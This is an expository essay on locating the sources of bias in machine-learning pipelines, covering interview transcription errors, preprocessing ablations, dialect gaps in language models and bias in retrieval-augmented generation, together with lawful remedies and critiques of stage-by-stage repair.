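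Suppose a speech recognizer loses a key phrase 10% of the time for native speakers and 20% of the time for second-language speakers. If an applicant says the phrase once, it reaches the model for 90% of native speakers and 80% of second-language speakers. If the applicant says something equivalent in three places, any one of them is enough, and the errors are independent, the figures rise to 99.9% and 99.2%, and the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 0.7.

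Repetition doesn't help if the model counts the phrases. Three mentions would be counted as 2.7 on average for native speakers and 2.4 for second-language speakers, and the second count would stay 11% lower however long the interview. The tutoring system reports this kind of count, so more recordings would make each tutor's figure steadier but would not restore the talk moves that the system regularly misses.

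Dropped words affect a model that uses proportions less than one that uses counts. If an applicant says 600 words, 12 of them about planning, and the recogniser drops a fifth of her words at random, the transcript will contain on average 480 words, 9.6 of them about planning. The count falls by a fifth, but the share stays at 2%. The share changes only if the recogniser loses words about planning more or less often than other words, as it might if some sounds in her accent are harder to recognise than others.

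Retraining can also weaken the effect of transcription errors. Suppose two phrases are equally good signs of conscientiousness. The recogniser always catches one but misses the other for 40% of second-language speakers and 10% of native speakers. A model trained on accurate transcripts might award half a point for each phrase. Among equally conscientious people who say both, native speakers would then average 0.95 points and second-language speakers 0.80.

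The fragile phrase would predict the ratings less well in the recogniser's own transcripts, so a model trained on them would give it less weight. If the model gave 0.2 points for that phrase and 0.8 for the reliable one, the averages would be 0.98 and 0.92, and the gap would fall from 0.15 to 0.06. This may partly explain why Hickman and colleagues found so little bias in the scores, since they trained their models on each kind of transcript.

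Retraining works only if the model has other reliable information to use. If the recogniser misses 20% of every kind of word for one group and 5% for another, changing the weights on word counts won't close the gap unless the model can also distinguish the groups. The tutoring study supports this, because training on Whisper's transcripts did little for Black tutors. Each utterance had only a few words, so it may not have contained any other useful information.

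Errors can also fade because the model makes little use of the words. Booth and colleagues' agreeableness scores predicted almost nothing, so biased transcripts could hardly have made them less accurate. A finding that transcription bias doesn't spread is therefore most informative when the transcripts clearly improve the predictions.

### Removing one step at a time

Researchers can also test the steps between raw data and a model by comparing a pipeline with and without a change. *Fair Preprocessing* (Biswas and Rajan, 2021) did this for 69 such steps in 37 pipelines, most of them from Kaggle, a website where programmers share their work. The pipelines used five public datasets, including credit applications, census records and the *Titanic*'s passenger list.

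For each step, they trained one version of the pipeline with it and one without it, and had both versions make predictions about the same people. They repeated this ten times with different divisions of the data. A few steps, such as converting categories into numbers, were impossible to remove, so Biswas and Rajan replaced them with an alternative that had shown no bias. Their simplest measure of a step's effect is

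effect = G_u / n_u − G_p / n_p

Here G is the number of people in a group whose prediction became favourable because of the step, minus the number whose prediction became unfavourable, and n is the size of the group. The disadvantaged group is u and the advantaged group is p, so a positive effect favours the disadvantaged group. This measure counts any change in favourable predictions, even a justified one. Three other versions use the recorded outcomes to count changes in correct or mistaken predictions, so they are closer to measuring bias in the psychometric sense.

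One credit pipeline applied two steps to the features, one that compressed them and one that selected the most predictive. With neither step, women received favourable predictions 11.7 percentage points less often than men. With both, they received them 0.5 points more often. The selection step narrowed the gap by rejecting more people of both sexes, especially men. It turned a favourable prediction into an unfavourable one for 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men.

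Those rejections account for only 2.5 points of the 12.2-point change in the gap. Biswas and Rajan say the compression step alone did not cause the change, so the rest may come from predictions that became favourable or from the two steps acting together. If the steps interact, removing one at a time will not show how much each contributed, as in the earlier example of a recogniser and a reviewer who reject some of the same people.

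Some of the harmful steps look like routine data cleaning. Several pipelines deleted every record with a missing value, which removed 7.4% of the census records and 20.2% of the *Titanic* passenger records. Records from minority groups often have more gaps, so deleting incomplete records leaves the model with fewer examples of those groups. In the *Titanic* pipelines, filling the gaps with an average or the most common value introduced less bias than deleting the records.

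Numbering categories can also cause problems by imposing a false order on them. One *Titanic* pipeline turned surnames into a feature with 667 distinct values and numbered them, which in effect ranked some surnames above others. Giving each category its own yes-or-no column avoids this, and Biswas and Rajan found no bias from that method.

Another pipeline extracted titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the passengers' names, which created a large difference between its predictions for men and women. It is less clear whether this difference is bias, because women were much more likely to survive the sinking. A title that reveals sex therefore improves the predictions, and part of the new gap reflects a real difference in the outcome. An employer could not justify extracting titles from application forms in this way if sex were irrelevant to the job.

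Methods that change the balance of the training examples had the largest effects. When one outcome is rare, developers often delete examples of the more common outcome or create artificial examples of the rarer one. Earlier research had suggested that these methods could improve fairness, but they increased bias in three of the four datasets where Biswas and Rajan compared them. Keeping only the most predictive features often increased bias as well. Rescaling the features usually had little effect.

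Even rescaling could matter, depending on the classifier. In the credit data, the same rescaling method favoured one group when a random forest made the predictions and the other group when a nearest-neighbour classifier did. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts from the most similar past cases, and rescaling changes which cases count as similar. A random forest uses only the order of the values, so rescaling alone should hardly affect it. The random forest result probably came from another step or from chance, since the dataset has only 1,000 people and its results varied from run to run.

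A step can also treat groups unequally without any visible effect on the predictions. A pipeline for predicting reoffending in Florida excluded defendants with more than 30 days between arrest and screening, and earlier researchers noticed that its filters removed more men than women. Biswas and Rajan measured an effect of less than half a percentage point and concluded that the filtering was harmless. But their analysis of this dataset compared racial groups, so it doesn't show whether the filters affected men and women differently.

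Single steps usually had effects in the same direction as the change in the whole pipeline's gap, with exceptions in the census data. Biswas and Rajan used this pattern to offset one step with another. Deleting examples of the more common outcome had favoured the advantaged group in the credit data. With the classifier that relies on similar cases, the rescaling method that most favoured the disadvantaged group also cancelled the most bias. With another classifier, XGBoost, the most successful rescaling method had effects in different directions on different measures, so a developer could not easily have predicted its success.

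All of these effects depend on the rest of the pipeline. The method measures what would happen if a developer removed one step from a particular system, and the result may change if the developer replaces the classifier. Three of the four measures also rely on the recorded outcomes being correct, which is risky when those outcomes are human judgements.

### Language-model pipelines

Recent studies have applied the same approach to language models. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared reasoning problems written in standard American English with the same problems in African American Vernacular English. Because the content is the same, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the wording. Models from four families, including GPT-5.5, did better on the standard versions.

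A tokenizer cuts text into chunks before a language model processes it. Dialect texts needed slightly more chunks per word, which made the tokenizer a plausible cause of the accuracy gap. Yang bypassed the tokenizer in nine smaller models by feeding them one character at a time. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way the tokenizer cuts up a question is probably not the main cause.

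That test doesn't completely rule out the tokenizer as a source of bias. The models had learned from text tokenized in the usual way, and that training may have built in the tokenizer's effects before Yang removed it. The interview study avoided this problem by training a new model for each kind of transcript, but doing so for a large language model would be very expensive.

Yang found differences at other stages too. All nine base models predicted dialect text less well than standard text. Eight of ten reward models, which score answers while a language model is in training, gave detectably different scores to the same problem and answer depending on the dialect. On average, the standard version scored higher for algorithm problems and the dialect version scored higher for logic and planning.

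Yang's measurements show a difference between dialects at every step, but they don't establish Yang's conclusion that the disadvantage builds up with each one. In the terms of the 2021 framework, they show manifestations but don't identify sources. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments can't identify when the disparities arise. A reward model that prefers dialect in planning problems might even reduce the gap there.

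Retrieval-augmented generation is easier to separate into stages. A retriever finds documents related to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, altered a small retriever so that it favoured male or female public figures, or liberal or conservative views, to varying degrees. They connected 20 versions for each topic to six language models. They define bias as a lean towards one side on questions that allow either answer, so their results concern how a lean spreads, not errors in assessing people.

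The lean of the answers rose in a straight line with the lean of the documents:

lean of answers = s × lean of documents + constant

The lean runs from −1 to 1, and s is the share of a change in the documents that reaches the answers. It corresponds to the 0.8 by which the shared model multiplied the gap in the three-stage example. Kim and colleagues' figures for political questions imply an s of about 1.0 for the largest Llama model and 0.6 for the smallest. The same repair to the retriever would therefore change the largest model's answers more than the smallest's.

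A model's own lean was a poor predictor of the whole system's lean. Without documents, the largest Llama model leaned strongly towards liberal answers, at −0.81. With documents, the line for the same model passes close to zero when the documents are balanced, so they largely replaced its own preference. On gender, combining the retriever and the model sometimes produced a stronger lean than either had separately, so a developer could not have calculated the system's lean by adding up separate measurements of its components.

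Kim and colleagues used one document per question. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) used several. They found that a weighted sum of the documents' leans, with a separate weight for each position in the list, predicted the lean of the answers for new combinations of documents in 17 of 24 settings. Any one position mattered less as the number of documents grew. But if all the documents lean the same way, adding more of them doesn't make the answer more balanced.

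Similar figures at two stages are weaker evidence than an experiment of this sort. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that irrelevant demographic cues led to fairness violations in 28.5% of tests at the retrieval stage and in up to 33% for the complete system. The paper concludes that the problem begins with retrieval. That is plausible, but the totals could be similar even if the cues affected retrieval for some questions and answers for others. Tracing the problem between stages would require knowing how often an altered answer followed an altered set of documents.

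*Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reduced unfairness by changing the reranker, which reorders the documents the retriever has found, while keeping the retriever and language model the same. One reason the paper gives for changing the reranker instead of the retriever is that a retriever trained for fairness may leave out relevant documents, which no later stage can recover, whereas a reranker only changes their order.

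## What a stage-by-stage assessment tells a developer to do

Booth and colleagues suggest that breaking a system down into exchanges of information will make assessments of bias and fairness "more prescriptive". They don't say what a prescriptive assessment would contain, and in their case study they only recommend further investigation of the gaps they found.

For a developer to act on an assessment, it has to identify the suspected source of the bias, a person who can change that source, a test that could show the suspicion is wrong, and a remedy. "The scores are biased against second-language speakers" includes none of these, so the developer doesn't know where to start.

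### Testing a transcription service

Suppose an employer suspects that its transcription service puts second-language speakers at a disadvantage. The 2021 diagram, together with the advice of Booth and colleagues to compare experiments that differ by small changes, suggests the following procedure:

1. Draw the handoffs and write down who controls each one. An answer passes from the applicant to the recording, the transcript, the features, the score and the shortlist. Separately, raters listen to the recordings and supply the labels. A product manager chose the transcription service, and the personnel department hired the raters.
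2. At each handoff, ask what irrelevant information could get in and what relevant information could get lost. The service may drop words or invent them, and the raters may react to an accent.
3. Measure what enters the suspected stage and what leaves it. The developer pays people to transcribe 200 interviews, 100 from each group, and counts the words that the service lost.
4. Replace that stage with a better version and leave the rest alone. Here, the developer gives the human transcripts to the same model.
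5. Measure the decision again, because a change in scores may or may not change the shortlist.

The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers. The gap is the native speakers' average score minus the second-language speakers' average, in standard deviations.

| Words lost, native speakers | Words lost, second-language speakers | Gap with the service | Gap with human transcripts | What to do next |
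|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.10 | Replace the service |
| 5% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.38 | Examine the raters and the other features, and retest the service if the model changes |
| 5% | 6% | 0.40 | 0.39 | Examine the raters and the other features |

The first two results are both realistic, since biased transcripts distorted the tutoring system's counts but did not meaningfully affect the mock interview scores.

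In the first row, the applicants' answers were the same in both kinds of transcript, so the service accounts for 0.30 of the gap. The other 0.10 could be a real difference or come from the raters. If scores follow a normal distribution and a fixed cut-off passes 10% of native speakers, about 46 in 1,000 second-language speakers pass with the service's transcripts, and about 84 would pass with accurate ones. The developer can tell the product manager what is wrong and how much a better service could help.

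Scoring the same people twice also makes a small study more precise. If switching transcripts typically moves a person's score by about 0.3 standard deviations, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 people per group. If the developer used the service for one set of people and human transcripts for another, each gap alone would have a standard error of 0.14.

Human transcription is a noisy channel too. Transcribers who don't know an accent will mishear some of it, and the test will understate the service's effect. A model trained on the service's transcripts may also handle human transcripts badly, so the developer should repeat the comparison with a model trained on human transcripts. The employer will probably buy another automatic service instead of paying human transcribers, so the developer should test that service too.

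### Matching the remedy to the stage

It is easy to recommend a better transcription service when transcription introduces the bias, but the remedy is less obvious when the bias comes from the ratings or the training method. In *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 328 articles on reducing algorithmic bias and assessed which methods an employer could lawfully use. The table gives their main findings.

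| Stage | Remedy | Effect on accuracy | Lawful in US hiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Collect or copy more examples from a scarce group | May improve it for that group | Yes |
| Labels | Copy selected examples until the groups' average ratings match | Small loss | Probably |
| Features | Delete features that differ strongly between groups | Usually a loss | Probably |
| Features | Transform features differently for each group | Little loss | No |
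| Prediction | Train for accuracy and a small group gap at the same time | Often little loss | Probably |
| Prediction | Train a separate model for each group | May improve it | No |
| Decision | Use different cut-offs, or reverse close decisions, by group | Larger loss | No |

The dividing line is whether the employer must know an applicant's group to score her. Hickman and colleagues argue that the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bans separate cut-offs and other score adjustments by group, also rules out group-specific features and models. Some legal scholars think separate models could be lawful, but Hickman and colleagues strongly disagree.

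The rule can also block repairs to a faulty measurement. Booth and colleagues conclude that facial-expression software used in US hiring cannot lawfully use skin colour to correct its lower accuracy for darker skin. Adjusting the brightness of every video in the same way would presumably be lawful, as would training a speech recogniser on a wider range of accents, because neither requires knowing anyone's group. This is a practical reason to prefer repairs near the source.

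Developers can probably lawfully use group membership before a system goes into service, for instance to choose between two models. Hickman and colleagues note that no court had ruled on this, and they rely partly on advice the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission gave in 2023, before the federal government turned against the disparate-impact doctrine. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion test after seeing the results by race. An employer should therefore test and repair its system before it scores real applicants.

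Many of the remedies in the table close a gap between groups whatever its cause, so they can do harm after a wrong diagnosis. Hickman and colleagues give an approximate formula for bias in predicting a later outcome such as job performance:

predictive bias ≈ d(performance) − r × d(scores)

Suppose one group scores 0.5 standard deviations higher than another and later performs 0.2 standard deviations better, and the correlation r between scores and performance is 0.4. The bias is 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0, so the scores predict performance correctly for both groups. If the developer halves the gap in scores and r stays the same, the bias becomes 0.1, and the scores now overestimate the lower-scoring group's performance. But the formula can't show whether supervisors underrate that group. If they do, the performance gap is itself an error, and halving the gap in scores may be right.

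### Deleting the features that reveal sex

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) tested one of these remedies in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, a companion experiment to the framework. From 733 people who had recorded mock interviews, they selected 262 men and 262 women with almost equal average hireability ratings, so a difference in ratings could not explain any sizeable gap between men's and women's scores.

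To find the features that reveal sex, they repeatedly trained a random forest to predict it and deleted the ten most useful features, until none remained. They then went back to the set from which the forest could predict sex no better than chance. That set contained about 3,760 of the 5,653 word features, but only 8 of the 125 voice features and none of the 250 face and body features.

They also tried gender-norming, which standardises each feature separately for men and women. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the data. Accuracy is the correlation between scores and ratings. The measure of how well the features predict sex runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

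| Features | Accuracy | Prediction of sex | Accuracy for women minus men | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| All, gender-normed | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| All except those that reveal sex | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Words only | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice only | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Face and body only | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

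Deleting the features closed the difference in accuracy, but overall accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.38. For an employer who shortlists the top 10%, this lowers the shortlist's average rating from about 0.81 to 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. Men and women had equal ratings, so knowing someone's sex could not by itself have improved the predictions. The loss must come mostly from other information in the deleted features. For example, a phrase that women use more often may also indicate a good team leader.

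Gender-norming would be unlawful in US hiring, and it also didn't work. With word features alone, it raised the score for predicting sex from 0.73 to 0.99. This is probably because standardising turns a count of zero into one number for every man and a slightly different number for every woman, so a decision tree can infer an applicant's sex from a word that the applicant didn't use.

Booth and colleagues prefer the models without the features that reveal sex. Their figures arguably better support using only applicants' words and deleting no features, which lowered accuracy by just 0.01 and gave the same adverse impact ratio. Another reason to use only words is that, according to Hickman and colleagues, structured interviews are meant to assess what applicants say, so scoring their faces or voices contaminates the assessment.

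This experiment does not reliably establish any of the differences between the sexes. All 100 runs used the same 524 people, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the spread between runs is a lower bound on the uncertainty. With 262 people of each sex, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so chance could explain a difference of 0.09. The adverse impact ratios are even weaker evidence. Each ratio divides the smaller selection rate by the larger, so if the employer awarded 52 places by lottery, the ratio would average about 0.82, and nearly half of the lotteries would fail the four-fifths rule.

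### Correcting inputs or outputs

An employer that buys a model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it can alter the features before they reach the model or alter the model's yes-or-no answers afterwards. Khodadadian and colleagues compared the two options by how accurate the final answers are and how far they depart from separation.

Altering the features can provably achieve everything that altering the model's answers can, if and only if the model always accepts at least one possible row of features and always rejects at least one other. For example, replacing a rejected applicant's features with a row the model always accepts gets her accepted.

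Under fairly mild conditions, altering the features can do strictly better, because they still distinguish between people to whom the model gives the same answer. Suppose a model accepts everyone who gives long answers. In group b, it rejects 80 people with short answers:

| Short answers | People | Suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | 40 | 30 |
| Vague wording | 40 | 10 |

The employer wants to accept 30 more suitable people from this group. If it can see only that the model rejected all 80, it has to accept 60 of them at random, and 30 of those will be unsuitable. If it can see the features, it can relabel the 40 precise answers as long, which also lets in 30 suitable people but only 10 unsuitable ones.

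Both corrections depend on the applicant's group, so neither would be lawful in US hiring. Khodadadian and colleagues also define a correction of the features that does not use group, but it can never reduce the disparity more than the version that does, and it may reduce it less. The proofs assume that the employer knows exactly how group, features and suitability are related, which in practice means trusting the labels.

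The altered features in the example describe long answers that nobody gave. A better speech recogniser would instead supply words that the applicants really said. The theorem doesn't cover that kind of repair, so it doesn't prove that early repairs are better than late ones.

### What the diagram adds to a list

All of this assumes that the developer has thought of the right source of bias. To avoid overlooking one, developers could work from a list, such as the seven sources of harm in Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*.

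| Source of harm | Example in an interview system | Place in the 2021 diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Women have had fewer chances to lead teams, so accurate records of experience favour men | Before the participant sends anything |
| Representation | The training interviews include few second-language speakers | Stakeholders' choice of participants |
| Measurement | Transcripts lose words, or raters mark down an accent | Observers and the channels to them |
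| Aggregation | One formula scores groups whose openness shows in different ways | Stakeholders' choice of model |
| Learning | The training method exaggerates a small difference | Stakeholders' choice of training method |
| Evaluation | The developer tests the system only on native speakers | Stakeholders' evaluation |
| Deployment | Managers use a hiring score to decide promotions | After the diagram ends |

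The category "measurement" covers a weak connection, a harsh rater and a faulty eye tracker, although different people are responsible for them and they need different tests. A developer who draws a diagram of the handoffs in the pipeline has to consider each of them. The diagram also lets her rule out possible sources of bias, such as file storage.

The list is better than the diagram on aggregation and learning because it includes them by name. Historical harm doesn't fit the channel picture, because even a perfect channel would transmit it. The list and the diagram both take little time to use, so a developer can use both.

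It is unclear whether either helps people find more faults. Booth and colleagues illustrate their framework but don't test it on practitioners. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reports discouraging results from a classroom exercise with a similar approach. In a graduate course, 37 students who had all taken at least one machine-learning class heard a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm. Small teams then had 30 minutes to pick a field, describe a harm, suggest where it came from and propose a remedy.

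Many teams struggled. One working on child welfare tried to explain harm to Black communities by saying that the software recorded race only as White, Black or Other, though this could hardly have caused the disparity. To fix the problem, it proposed choosing the training examples at random. Other teams blamed "biased data" and asked for more comprehensive data. Members of the organ transplant team disagreed about whether the model predicted who *should* receive an organ or who *would*.

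The exercise had no comparison group and half an hour is very little time, so it doesn't show that the lecture was useless. It does suggest that knowing about the stages isn't enough. Asking about contamination and deficiency at each handoff might have made the answers more specific, because "biased data" doesn't answer the question of what the transcript leaves out. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in a pipeline, giving some developers the diagram, some the list and some neither, and counting the faults and false alarms each group reports.

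Black and colleagues also describe a real search that covered only one stage. In 2020 the lending company Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax investigate its model for racial discrimination. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They then tried many combinations of features to find a model with a smaller disparity and similar performance. They found one that performed somewhat worse, but by then Upstart had already updated its model. Black and colleagues argue that better tools for locating the source of the disparity might have led to a better model sooner. That is plausible, but nobody reran the search with such tools to test it.

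Their survey of fairness research suggests why such tools are scarce. Most of the work concerned statistical modelling, and much less dealt with how a problem is framed, whether a system is viable or what happens after release.

### Objections to repairing one stage at a time

A complete diagram may contain dozens of possible sources of bias, and it doesn't show which to test first. A developer can start with tests that are easy to run and could lead to an easy repair. Replacing a stage with a nearly perfect version, as with the human transcripts, is especially useful because it gives a rough upper limit on what any repair of that stage could achieve, as long as the other stages stay the same. If that limit is low, the developer can move on to another stage.

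A weakness of this reply is that nobody has a nearly perfect version of the raters. A team that follows the measurements will tend to repair transcripts and microphones, where progress is visible, and leave a larger error in the ratings uncorrected. The experiment that puts men's and women's names on identical transcripts can test part of the rating stage, and developers should probably run it early even though it offers no ready-made repair.

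A more fundamental criticism is that the diagram takes the system's existence for granted. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes a decision, and that we can learn little about it from an algorithm's statistics. In his view, vendors of hiring software have gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding independent checks of whether their products work. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave much higher scores when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the same recording. Narayanan believes such a tool would be demeaning even if it treated men and women identically. He adds that employers use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, an unfairness that comparisons within a single system cannot reveal. He calls work on the software's fairness "a bandage for a bandage"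 because hiring was already broken and the software covers this up.

Part of this criticism is less damaging than it seems. A bookshelf in the background that raises scores is contamination, and a developer who asked what irrelevant information could reach the model might well think of it. Booth and colleagues also treat validity as a separate requirement, and they dismissed their own agreeableness scores on those grounds. The evidence on whether hiring tools work is thin, but some exists. In Avery and colleagues' study, an AI tool's interview scores weakly predicted who would have a new job or role a year later.

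The rest of the criticism stands. Measurements at the handoffs between stages can't settle whether an employer should make people perform for a camera, so someone has to ask this before drawing the pipeline diagram. Black and colleagues make the system's viability the first stage of the pipeline, which at least raises the question.

Narayanan also points out that people often have no way to appeal automated decisions. Appeals could support the stage-by-stage approach if, for example, an employer showed applicants their transcripts and let them correct mistakes before the model assigns a score. This would fix errors at the transcription stage without anyone needing to know an applicant's first language, although it would help only applicants with the time and confidence to make corrections.

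Finally, repairing every stage separately may not repair the whole pipeline, because errors at different stages can mask or compound one another. Narayanan gives an example from Kentucky, where judges began to use risk scores when setting bail. The change benefited white defendants more than Black defendants, although the scores were no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Perfecting the scores would not have removed this difference. A developer who remeasured the decisions would find it only by comparing defendants across the state, not just within each judge's courtroom.

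Remedies can also interact. Hickman and colleagues report that little research covers combinations. One study found that applying one remedy to the data and then another during training worked better than either alone, but in other studies, averaging the results of several remedies of the same kind made fairness worse than using one. A remedy that improves the figures for a whole group can also hurt some of its members. Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, which breaks systems down to study each type of bias separately, identifies cases where fairness constraints left certain subgroups significantly worse off. After each repair, a developer should also check the final decisions for smaller groups, such as older second-language speakers, as far as sample sizes allow.
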